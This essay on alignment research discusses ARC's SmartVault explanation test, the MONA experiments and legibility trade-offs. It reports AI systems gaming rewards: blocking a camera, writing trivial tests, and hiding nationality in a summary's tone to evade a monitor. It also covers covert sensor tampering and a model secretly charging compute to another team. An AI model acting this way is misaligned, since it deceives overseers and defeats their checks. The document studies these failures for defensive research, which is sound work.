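Engineers might add accepted plans to the trusted set to reduce false alarms. Xu describes a similar approach, which puts mechanisms seen during training on a "white list" and retrains on more samples to lower the false-alarm rate. But he assumes that the samples keep coming from the same distribution. If the new samples are plans that a planner found and the test accepted, unusual causes could gradually come to count as normal. This is an inference from ARC's rule, not a documented failure.

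Suppose there are 100,000 trusted cases with no tampering, *e* is 0.1%, and the planner accepts any plan that scores at least 0.9. It keeps finding plans with a 90% chance of relying on a lock and a 10% chance of tampering covertly. Each plan scores 0.9 and adds a tenth of a case of tampering to the trusted cases. After 1,011 such plans, tampering accounts for slightly more than 0.1% of the safe appearances. Every permitted set must then include tampering, so a plan that relies entirely on it scores 1.

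The simplest remedy is to keep the reference set fixed. The engineers would always compare new plans with the original 100,000 cases, and if they retrained the predictor, they would generate new explanations of its predictions for those same cases.

A stricter threshold would also work. If the planner accepts only plans that score at least 1 − *e*, which is 0.999 here, bad causes can account for at most 0.1% of each accepted plan's good appearance. Adding such plans cannot push the total share of bad causes above 0.1%.

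Both remedies also keep out good new defences. The quick-setting foam in Plan C would stay unfamiliar as long as only plans that passed the test were added. People could review the rejected plans and add those that looked harmless, but they could add covert tampering by mistake because it looks harmless too. In this example, 101 such mistakes would be enough to make tampering normal again.

### Explanations that only satisfy a judge

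A harmful plan could pass if a person or another AI judged the explanations and training rewarded the convincing ones. "The camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room" is clear and persuasive, but it is false for Plan E, the covert theft. Rewarding such explanations would bring back the problem of the human simulator. Similarly, if engineers rewarded a predictor for having neurons that researchers found interesting, training might produce neurons that respond neatly to diamonds and robbers but have no effect on the predictions.

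In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post on the test, Charlie Steiner asks whether a second AI would have to check the first one's reasoning, and a third the second's. Christiano replies that there is no second AI. The system searches for an explanation, and a formal procedure can verify what it finds. The explanation has to show which activations are correlated and how this leads to the predictions, so it can't just assert that the predictor works. Neurons that had no effect on the predictions would add nothing to the explanation.

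This is a good reply, but formal checking protects refusals better than acceptances. The planner refuses a plan if the system finds a permitted set of causes that explains the trusted cases but not the new plan. Once the system has found such a set, checking it is easy. The planner accepts a plan when no such set exists, which is harder to confirm, and a search that stops too early could let a theft through. With 50 causes there are already about 10¹⁵ possible sets. Shortcuts exist when the causes simply add up, but the explanation of a real network may not be so simple. (Christiano's comment reverses the last step and treats a failed search as a warning, which contradicts the rule in his post.)

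The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later plan also relies on a judge, in this case a detector that decides which outputs are catastrophic. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC accepts that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

### Can visible tampering expose the covert kind?

People might recognise covert tampering by its likeness to tampering they can see. To look for that likeness, engineers could change the plan slightly and see whether the false picture becomes impossible. They could also use the predictor to see what would happen if the vault carried out only half the plan. Half a genuine defence might let the robber take the diamond, but every camera would show the theft, whereas half a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

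This check doesn't work if any small change makes the whole plan fail, as with the earlier device that cuts the power unless the commands match a code. Every change leaves the vault idle, and the predicted video shows an ordinary theft, just as it would if a genuine defence had failed.

A plan can also be this fragile without a special device. If step 17 prepares for step 140, changing either one may ruin everything that follows. A visible version of the same trick may exist, but it might use completely different commands, so only someone who understood both plans would see that they were similar.

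A wide search would tend to find the fragile plans. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 tampering plans in the earlier example have a visible relative and 100 do not. If the check catches all 9,900 and passes every plan that protects the diamond, 100 tampering plans remain alongside 100 good ones.

The best reply is to also refuse fragile plans by requiring that a plan still roughly work after small changes. That would rule out the device with the code. It might also rule out Plan B, whose hundreds of actuator movements may need to be exactly coordinated. Testing half a plan can cause false alarms too. If a robber is trying to doctor the cameras and the vault's plan defends all of them, half the plan may defend only some, and the cameras' footage will conflict even though the full plan is good.

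### Which failures would better data prevent?

Contaminated data and gradual widening depend on which cases enter the trusted set, so engineers can prevent both by controlling that set. Controlling the set does not make abstention work if training has produced a human simulator, which is equally confident about Plans B and E even when every training label is correct. Harm outside the question and the fragile plans also result from how the checks are designed, although engineers can add a question once they have thought of a harm.

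In the comments under ARC's post, Ramana Kumar suggests a deeper design failure. The predictor's concept of an object staying in place might match ours in every trusted case but also include some new kind of theft. The normal explanation would then still apply after the diamond was stolen.

Christiano answers that the test covers every part of the explanation that is enough to account for the trusted cases, and only one of these parts has to fail on the theft. He could not construct a case in which none of them failed, and tentatively thought it impossible. Kumar objects that the approach is unfalsifiable, because a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone must almost by definition have an unusual explanation for the good picture. Christiano replies that people can look for two clearly different mechanisms that no explanation of this kind can separate.

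ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its closest example from number theory. Fermat's test for whether *n* is prime takes a smaller number *a*, calculates *aⁿ*, divides by *n* and checks that the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few non-primes called Carmichael numbers, such as 1729 (7 × 13 × 19).

These exceptions are very rare, with only 646 below a billion compared with about 51 million primes. But if a search looks for a multiple of 7 larger than 7 that always passes the test, it can find only Carmichael numbers, because no such multiple is prime.

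A predictor might similarly have a computation that responds both to a safe diamond and to tampering, with no efficient way to tell which of the two caused the response. Mathematicians eventually found tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but there is no obvious way to derive those tests automatically from Fermat's test. Christiano knew of no clear case where separating two mechanisms was impossible. Even so, he guessed there was only about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be separated under a general rule strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

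If that rule is false, a direct translator may be impossible to learn even from perfect labels, because its correct answers would distinguish the two mechanisms. A conservative reporter would then have the same problem as the explanation test. ARC suggests one possible solution, which is to make the sensors so hard to fool that no plan could do it by accident. Engineers would then examine the process that proposed the plan, because that process may distinguish tampering from honest work even where the predictor cannot.

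## What if people must be able to follow the plan?

A stricter rule would allow a plan only if people can see why it should work. The explanation test doesn't require anyone to understand the plan. The two rules give different results for two of the vault's working plans. The explanation test can accept Plan B, but the stricter rule rejects it because nobody can follow its actuator movements. The stricter rule can accept Plan C, which the explanation test rejects, because people can understand quick-setting foam even if no trusted case contained any.

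The stricter rule can also stop tampering that nobody has noticed. Someone who reads the commands for Plan E may not realize that the commands will put a perfect picture in front of the camera. But the reader will also see no reason why the commands should keep the diamond safe, which is enough to refuse the plan.

### Judging reasons instead of results

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write the software for its website. The company could run the code, monitor how much computing power it uses and read what users report in the first hour, which is outcome-based evaluation. Under process-based evaluation, it would instead read the code, ask the system to explain its choices and judge both without running the code.

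Outcome-based evaluation usually reveals more than process-based evaluation. Running an engineer's code is a very good way to check it, especially when the engineer is more skilled than the reviewer. But outcome-based evaluation also rewards anything that makes the first hour look good, including code that alters the logs or deletes complaints. If the company discovers this tampering a month later and trains the system not to do it, the system may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that people discover within a month. The company would see the same improvement in both cases. Process-based evaluation rewards a cover-up only if the reviewers approve of the code that carries it out.

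The company would have good reason to fix any tampering it noticed, because the tampering would harm it much as a dishonest accountant would. But training away the visible cases is quick, and it is much harder to find out whether the underlying tendency has gone.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's 2021 report, discusses the benefits of carrying out only the AI plans that make sense to people. One of her examples shows how training can reward deception by accident. People reward a model for writing good code and spending little on experiments. The model secretly uses extra computing power and charges it to another team. Its code improves and its costs seem unchanged, so it earns a higher reward. If people had to understand how the model would get its results before it could go ahead, they would at least have a chance to ask where the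 computing power was coming from.

Cotra describes a disagreement about how much such mistakes matter. Some people think rewarding deception even once in 10,000 times gives an advantage to a model that looks for those mistakes. Others compare training to raising a child who sometimes gets away with taking sweets, but is usually caught and grows up honest. Cotra considers the question open. If the first group is right, the argument for a strict rule is stronger, because no evaluator of results could be accurate enough.

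### Two ways to limit the predictor

Engineers could build the restriction into the predictor by training it to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. They would show people each plan, ask them what they expect the camera to show, and train the predictor on their answers. People could improve their answers by running experiments or listening to AI systems debate the plan.

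This predictor sounds like a human simulator, but it treats Plan E differently. A human simulator starts from an accurate predicted video, which shows the perfect picture. A predictor of human predictions produces that video only if people would expect it from the plan alone. Suppose people give the steel door a 95% chance of keeping the diamond on camera, and any plan they can't follow a 5% chance. Plans B and E both get 5%, so the planner chooses the door.

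ARC regards this as the obvious strategy for anyone willing to lose capability. It objects that the system could then predict only what people could predict with help. A predictor might detect from the footage that a lock was about to jam, but this training would teach it to predict that the lock would hold if that was what people expected. ARC would be interested in a method that kept the predictor's full ability, even if it required a great deal of computation, but it doesn't know of one.

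Engineers could instead reward the predictor for using human concepts. For example, they could give it a higher score when researchers found neurons in its network that stood for diamonds, robbers and cameras. Those neurons would also have to affect the predictions, and ARC knows of no good way to define that requirement. It thinks the proposal might work if researchers became good enough at interpreting networks, but that progress would then deserve most of the credit.

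ARC's main objection is again about capability. Unrestricted gradient descent may find concepts that predict better than human ones but that people can't understand. A company that insisted on human concepts might then get a worse predictor and lose business to a company that didn't. ARC grants that the approach could work if the predictor were only slightly worse and developers agreed to accept that, but wants a solution that doesn't depend on such an agreement.

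ARC argues that the same objection doesn't rule out penalties on the reporter. These penalties also push training away from the easiest solution, but the reporter should take much less compute to train than the predictor. If it takes 10% as much, doubling that adds only another 10% of the predictor's compute. Restricting the predictor's concepts, by contrast, could make all its predictions worse.

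Human concepts would make the predictor easier to read, since a reporter could look up a variable for the diamond's location instead of translating from an unfamiliar description of the room. Plan B would be no easier to follow, but the system could accept B and reject E even if nobody understood either plan. Limiting the predictor to human concepts may therefore block fewer good plans than requiring that people be able to follow every plan, provided that those concepts are good enough for accurate prediction.

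### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The most developed version of the restriction leaves the predictor alone and changes how an agent learns to plan. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call their method myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to consider only the immediate reward for each action. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later.

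In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r(s, a) + V(s′)*

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation and *V* is the total reward the agent expects from then on. Since *V* depends on the rewards that the agent actually receives later, a tampering plan that pays off at the end makes its early steps look valuable. MONA replaces *V* with the overseer's approval, *A*:

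*r(s, a) + A(s, a)*

The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. An early step towards tampering therefore gets no credit for the later reward, even if the agent could predict that reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a small sensor-tampering task called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a grid of 16 squares is supposed to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in.

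Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and earns 0.94, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 15 steps and earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. In the experiment, the overseer's approval was the reward that a well-behaved agent could expect from that point on. If pushing a box towards the camera adds four steps to the honest route, the well-behaved agent can expect only 0.90 in total, so MONA favours going straight to the hole. The overseer only had to see the first push as a waste of time, and didn't have to recognise it as tampering.

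MONA agents learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped after training with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering that strategy.

### Tests and loans

The other two experiments used language models. In one, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not asked to check that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the first model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA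 model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

Daniel Filan questions this result in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. If the scorer scored only correctness, a trivial test would score as well as a thorough one, and MONA would not favor the thorough one. Lindner replies that the scoring model probably also slightly favored thorough tests, although nobody had told it to. He thinks this is realistic, since people would also find ten identical tests odd. But he and his co-authors didn't run the version in which only correctness counted. MONA's success here may therefore depend on an overseer that penalizes the first step of a trick at least slightly.

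In the other test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

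The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its summaries never named the nationality, but they described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the model used that tone to make its decision. A monitor that read every summary found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

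In both tests, the same judges that MONA used also judged the ordinary models' intermediate steps. This process-based evaluation did not prevent the cheating when later results still affected the reward for earlier steps. The vault's owner would have to both judge the reasoning and keep the results out of the evaluation.

### When results leak into approval

The approval can also depend on results. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision. They used that decision's score as the approval. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen copy towards the right answer.

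They list several ways to construct approval, from safer to riskier. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to ask whether the action seems useful given that the agent will continue. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden code in a loan summary and bet on a high score without mentioning the cheating. Simulating the agent's full plan and approving it for its results loses most of the benefit.

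The original SmartVault does roughly that last thing, since people rate a predicted video of how the plan turns out. To get MONA's benefit, the vault's owner would have to judge the actions before seeing the video.

The owner would also have to divide the plan into small steps, because MONA doesn't prevent an agent from earning an undeserved reward within a single step, such as by writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test. The vault's planner proposes a complete sequence of commands, and if people approve or refuse it as a whole, the sequence is one very large step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but they admit that this may be a severe constraint for very capable systems.

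Selecting plans after training could also undo the protection. If engineers sampled a million plans from a MONA agent and kept the one with the best predicted video, they would again be rewarding plans for their results.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because the capability lost seemed to outweigh the danger prevented. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that experts at first took for a blunder. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer, because recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of one. If the approval is an expert's expected future reward, perfect training produces an agent that does at least as well as the expert.

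### Can a learned overseer replace a perfect one?

In the main Camera Dropbox tests, the approval came from an agent already known to behave well, which nobody would have for a real task. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer planning horizon to do the job reliably. This may be because the right and wrong first pushes differ so little, by only 0.04 in the worked example. With moderate errors, Farquhar and colleagues could still find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the job and short enough to prevent cheating.

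*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the perfect approval with a learned one. One small model estimates the chance that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the chance that it belongs to tampering. The approval is the difference between the two estimates. The first two rows of the table come from data that the MONA team released. Heath checked this data but did not train new agents to produce it.

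| Training | Tampered | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That agent usually failed to get even one box into the hole, so it was unlikely to block the camera and put in two. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to tamper. The experiment does show that good approval is hard to replace, even in a world of 16 squares.

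### Plans that people only think they understand

Any rule that relies on human understanding will let through some bad plans that people wrongly believe they follow. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a million candidates, people can follow 10 of the 100 good plans, but also wrongly think they see why 1 in every 100,000 bad plans would work. They will then accept about 10 bad plans and 10 good ones. For most accepted plans to work, people would have to make this mistake even less often.

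Explanations might help people follow more plans, but they could also lead people to accept more bad ones. Suppose the planner explains its proposals, and people can then follow 40 of the good plans but are misled by 1 in 10,000 bad plans. They now accept 40 good plans and about 100 bad ones, so the share of accepted plans that fail rises from half to about 71%. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain its actions before the overseer judges them, but note that this can make single-step cheating more likely. They also prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the person who gives it.

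Filan raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI system writing a book. A reader approves the first paragraph because they correctly expect the book to sell well, but they don't realise it will sell as propaganda for AI. The approval then rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner grants that such a plan could score well under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it, because the early steps of most tricks look strange or pointless.

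Filan thinks the danger is greatest when the overseer knows an intermediate amount, enough to foresee the good result but not the harm, and so approves the first step. An overseer who can't foresee the result gives that step no special credit, and one who foresees both the result and the harm refuses it. Lindner agrees but expects the dangerous case to be rare with people, because anyone who can predict the result that well would probably also notice how it would come about.

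His answer is less reassuring for the vault, because people can learn the result from a predictor without learning how it comes about. Someone who has seen the predicted video for Plan E knows that the diamond will appear on camera and may invent an innocent reason for it, which someone who has seen only the commands wouldn't be tempted to do.

### The six plans when people must follow them

Here people judge each plan from its commands, without seeing the predicted video.

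| Plan | What people can see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A steel door keeps the robber out | Accepted |
| B | Hundreds of movements with no clear purpose | Refused, though it works |
| C | Foam traps the robber | Accepted, if people understand the foam |
| D | Something covers the camera | Refused |
| E | Nothing that would protect the diamond | Refused, unless somebody explains it away |
| F | A machine that is supposed to guard the diamond | May be accepted, wrongly |

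MONA would treat E in much the same way if its preparations took several steps, since an overseer would see no use in them. But if the picture and the mechanism for moving it were already in place, one command could produce a good reading, and the immediate reward would favour it.

Plan F could pass because people can understand a plan to build a guard without understanding the guard. Filan describes a similar case, in which an AI system sets up a computer program or a company to pursue some goal. The overseer approves because they correctly expect the program or company to achieve the goal, but they can't foresee its methods. Lindner replies that such an overseer has let the result influence the approval, and he has no general way to prevent this. A ban on creating anything that pursues a goal would cover Plan F, but Filan doubts that people could apply it consistently, since even asking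 a friend for help might count.

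## How much capability does each kind of caution cost?

Every cautious rule makes the vault reject some plans that would have worked. Because the vault carries out only one plan, the capability cost is a better measure of the damage than the number of those plans. The capability cost is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the best plan the rule accepts.

Suppose the best plan is worth 30, the best plan with a familiar mechanism is worth 14, and the best plan that people can follow is worth 10. We then lose 16 by using the explanation test and 20 by requiring that people can follow the plan. These losses would be the same if each rule rejected only a dozen of a thousand good plans, as long as that dozen included all the best ones. We would lose nothing under a rule that rejected 999 of the thousand but kept the plan worth 30.

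In an earlier example, Plan A (the steel door) was worth 70 and Plan B (the actuator sequence that nobody can follow) was worth 90. Suppose Plan C, the foam, is worth 80. An ideal direct translator accepts B and loses nothing. Requiring a plan that people can understand leaves C as the best option, a loss of 10. A simulator of the suspicious person would lose about the same, since that person also distrusts plans they can't follow. The explanation test loses nothing if B's mechanism counts as familiar. If the explanation also has to cover B's actuator movements, only A remains and the loss is 20.

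A fixed rule can also sacrifice more value as planners improve. If a better planner raised the value of the best plan from 30 to 50, and people could still follow only plans worth up to 10, requiring a plan they could follow would sacrifice 40 instead of 20.

All these figures compare a rule with a perfect check, which nobody has. An owner who removed every restriction but had no way to recognise tampering would not reliably get the plan worth 30. In the example with a million candidates, tampering plans that looked good outnumbered protecting plans by 100 to 1.

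### Good plans with unusual causes

The Alignment Research Center raises the main objection to its own explanation test under the heading "Sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons". Suppose nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases, so the diamond always appeared on camera because nobody had touched it. The predictor may still have learned enough about foam elsewhere to predict that it would stop a robber. Foam stopping a robber and a robber doctoring the camera would both be new reasons for the diamond to appear on camera. The test can distinguish both from the normal reason, but it can't identify which one is welcome.

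ARC considers this much more serious than the false alarms caused by setting *e*, the limit on bad causes, too high. The rare defence rejected in the earlier calculation had a small share of the trusted cases. Here the defence's share is zero, so no value of *e* allows it. Collecting more cases without robberies wouldn't help either.

One of ARC's three reasons for pursuing the test anyway is that a planner limited to familiar mechanisms could still do things no person could, which would already reduce some serious risks. How much it could do depends on how the predictor organises its reasoning. Plan B is an example of what ARC has in mind, but nobody has measured how much value such plans would add in practice.

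ARC also points out that some uses of anomaly detection don't require the system to do anything unusual. One is guarding against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. If the model later began to act on that goal, a detector could flag the change, and engineers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. A false alarm would only cause a delay. ARC grants that this isn't enough if the shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

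This doesn't help much with the vault, because stopping a new kind of robbery may require the flagged plan. People could review the flagged plans and allow the foam, which they understand, but a new defence that nobody could understand would still be blocked.

The reason ARC considers most important is that the test may be repairable.

### Adding a pressure plate

ARC doubts that a single sensor is enough to solve the problem. A long chain of causes leads to a diamond appearing on camera, and the camera alone can't show which link people care about. Suppose the pedestal also has a pressure plate that registers the diamond's weight. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the foam stops a robber, the diamond is safe, and that one fact produces both good readings. To hide a theft, a robber has to fake each reading separately.

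The repair uses the fact that the two readings usually agree. Suppose the trusted cases contain no robberies, but in 10% of them the owner has taken the diamond away for cleaning. The camera then shows a diamond 90% of the time, and the plate registers its weight 90% of the time. If the readings were unrelated, both would be good 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In fact both are good 90% of the time, and an explanation has to account for the extra 9 percentage points. It can do so because both readings depend on whether the diamond is there. (If the diamond had been there in every trusted case, the readings would never have varied, and there would be no extra agreement to explain.)

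The original test looked for a set of causes that explained nearly all the good readings in the trusted cases but as little as possible of the new plan's good readings. The repaired test also requires the set to explain each of the new plan's readings separately, and then measures how much of their agreement the set explains.

Explaining the camera's reading under Plan C requires a link from the foam to the diamond being safe, and explaining the trusted cases requires a link from the diamond being safe to the two readings agreeing. Any set with both links also explains why both readings are good under Plan C, so the plan passes.

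Suppose a robber shows the camera a picture and puts a rock on the plate. A set can explain these readings with one link from the tampering to the camera and another to the plate. It can leave out that the robber arranged both together, because this isn't needed to explain the trusted cases. Then nothing in the set explains why the readings agree, and the plan fails.

ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, such as those based on cumulants. Whether it works more generally depends on how explanations divide credit among causes, so ARC mostly set the repair aside until it understood that better.

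A fake diamond with the right look and weight is a harder test, because a single object now produces both readings. The result depends on what the predictor's internal state contains. If the link between the readings in the trusted cases is that the original atoms are still in place, the fake lacks that link. The robber had to match the look for the camera and the weight for the plate separately, so the plan fails. But the link might be only that an object with a diamond's look and weight is on the pedestal. The swap is then a new way to put such an object there, and it passes for the same reason as the foam.

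The original test would have rejected the swap in both cases, because no trusted case contained one. The repair therefore gives up some protection in return for accepting new defences. An X-ray machine or a heat probe would narrow down what could produce all the readings and expose a fake made of glass and lead. A replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would give the same readings as the diamond on any sensor that examined only the object. ARC objected that the replica's atoms were in place for an unusual reason, but the repair is designed to allow unusual reasons at that point in the chain. Swapping in a perfect copy matters because the diamond in these examples stands for people, even if the owner of an actual diamond might not mind.

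The repair also affects Plan F, whose second machine takes the diamond. The original test rejected F if the predictor forecast that the machine itself would stop the robber, because that was a new kind of defence. The repaired test accepts F because the predictor wrongly represents the machine as keeping the diamond safe. Both effects are inferences from ARC's description, not experimental results.

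### Paying in computation

Caution can also take money or time without removing any plans. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls any extra burden of aligning a system an alignment tax. A performance tax, such as the loss of capability discussed in this section, makes the system worse at its work. A development tax takes researchers' time and computing power, and a time-to-deployment tax delays the system's release.

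This distinction helps explain why ARC prefers to change the reporter rather than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than the "unaligned benchmark", the same system trained without the safety measure. If training the reporter takes a tenth of the computation used to train the predictor, as in ARC's earlier comparison, doubling the reporter's computation roughly fits that limit, but doubling the predictor's does not.

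Requiring the predictor to reason in ways that people can follow could make it especially expensive to train. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They find it very plausible that a more powerful version would be much cheaper to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

The comparison assumes that training the reporter takes about 10% as much computation as training the predictor, which is hoped for but unmeasured. It also doesn't show whether the extra training would produce a direct translator. The explanation test leaves the predictor unchanged too, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to find the explanations. If it took ten times as much as training the predictor, the test would fail ARC's standard even if it accepted every good plan.

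### Would somebody else use the unrestricted system?

A large loss of capability matters more if other developers can avoid it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asks how a system compares with its rivals in performance, cost and date of availability, and discusses the danger that unaligned systems will outcompete aligned ones. ARC raised this kind of objection to limiting the predictor to human concepts, but it applies to any rule that greatly reduces capability. A security company that offers plans worth 14 because it uses the explanation test may have to drop the test if a rival offers plans that seem worth 30.

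Developers could agree to accept the loss of capability, or governments could require them to. The wiki entry *Alignment tax* lists this as one approach, alongside research that makes the loss small enough for developers to accept willingly. Such research would also make an agreement easier to keep, because developers would gain less by breaking it. A company that gives up 1 unit of value per plan has much less reason to cheat than one that gives up 16.

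The argument from competition also depends on the unrestricted system doing better. Suppose a failed plan loses the owner 1,000, and plans that pass the explanation test never fail. If the plan worth 30 has more than about a 1.6% chance of failing, the owner is better off with the plan worth 14, and would accept the test if they knew these figures.

But covert tampering hides the figures from the customer, who sees a diamond on camera and thinks the plan was worth 30. Even a customer who knows the risk may accept it if somebody else will bear the loss. Competition is therefore a strong argument against precautions only when the failures they prevent are hidden from customers or fall on other people. An agreement between developers would be most useful in those cases, but also harder to enforce, because an outsider would have trouble showing that a company's plans had failed.

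### The legibility tax

Nobody has measured how much capability each kind of caution takes away from a planner like the vault's. The closest measurements are of language models that solve math problems. Researchers have compared the accuracy of these models' solutions with their legibility, meaning how easily someone can check them.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on.

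Kirchner and colleagues then added a small verifier, a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. They rewarded the larger model, called the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it played a sneaky one. After each round, they trained a new verifier on data that included the prover's latest solutions. By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

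In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% with the verifier and 80% without it. Legibility therefore reduced the number of problems the model solved by about a quarter.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the loss of capability, because the prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that people could check. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They used a verifier in place of people and rewarded the second model, the translator, for keeping the solver's answer.

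| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver, followed by a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Using a separate translator almost eliminates the loss of capability. Kim and Lee observed that the rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

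This result somewhat supports ARC's preference for leaving the predictor alone. The solver kept its full ability, and all the extra training went into a model that worked on its output. In the vault, a translator of this kind might turn Plan B into an argument that people could check, which would reduce the capability lost by requiring that people understand the plan. But there may be no short argument that hundreds of actuator movements will trap a robber, whereas school mathematics problems nearly always have a short solution.

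The verifier also has to be trained on correct answers. If people labelled covert tampering as success, it would learn to accept arguments for Plan E. Kim and Lee check only that the translator keeps the solver's answer, not that the translator's argument matches how the solver reached that answer.

The gap between the prover and the verifier matters too. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. They can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect a verifier can be too weak to check anything useful. If people fell that far behind a planner, requiring that they understand its plans could make it almost useless.

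Newer work on monitoring models through their written reasoning also finds no fixed trade-off with capability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and variable link between a model's ability and how informative its reasoning is. For one small model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other subjects. For another, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in programming. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but this requires more computation.

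### Teaching people the machine's ideas

The capability lost by requiring plans that people can understand also depends on what people know, and they can learn more. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Some of its best moves come from ideas that human players would not consider, much like the AlphaGo move that a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned.

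Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and collected positions that illustrated it. They then tried to teach the concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know them. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Another check removed 27.1% of the rest because they weren't specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

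Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. Their scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

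In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later and come out ahead, even though the detour seems to waste a move. Each step is easy to follow once somebody has shown it. A grandmaster commenting on another puzzle for the same concept called one of its ideas "not natural".

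Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and each grandmaster saw only four puzzles per concept at each stage. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The filtering also favoured concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn quickly, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

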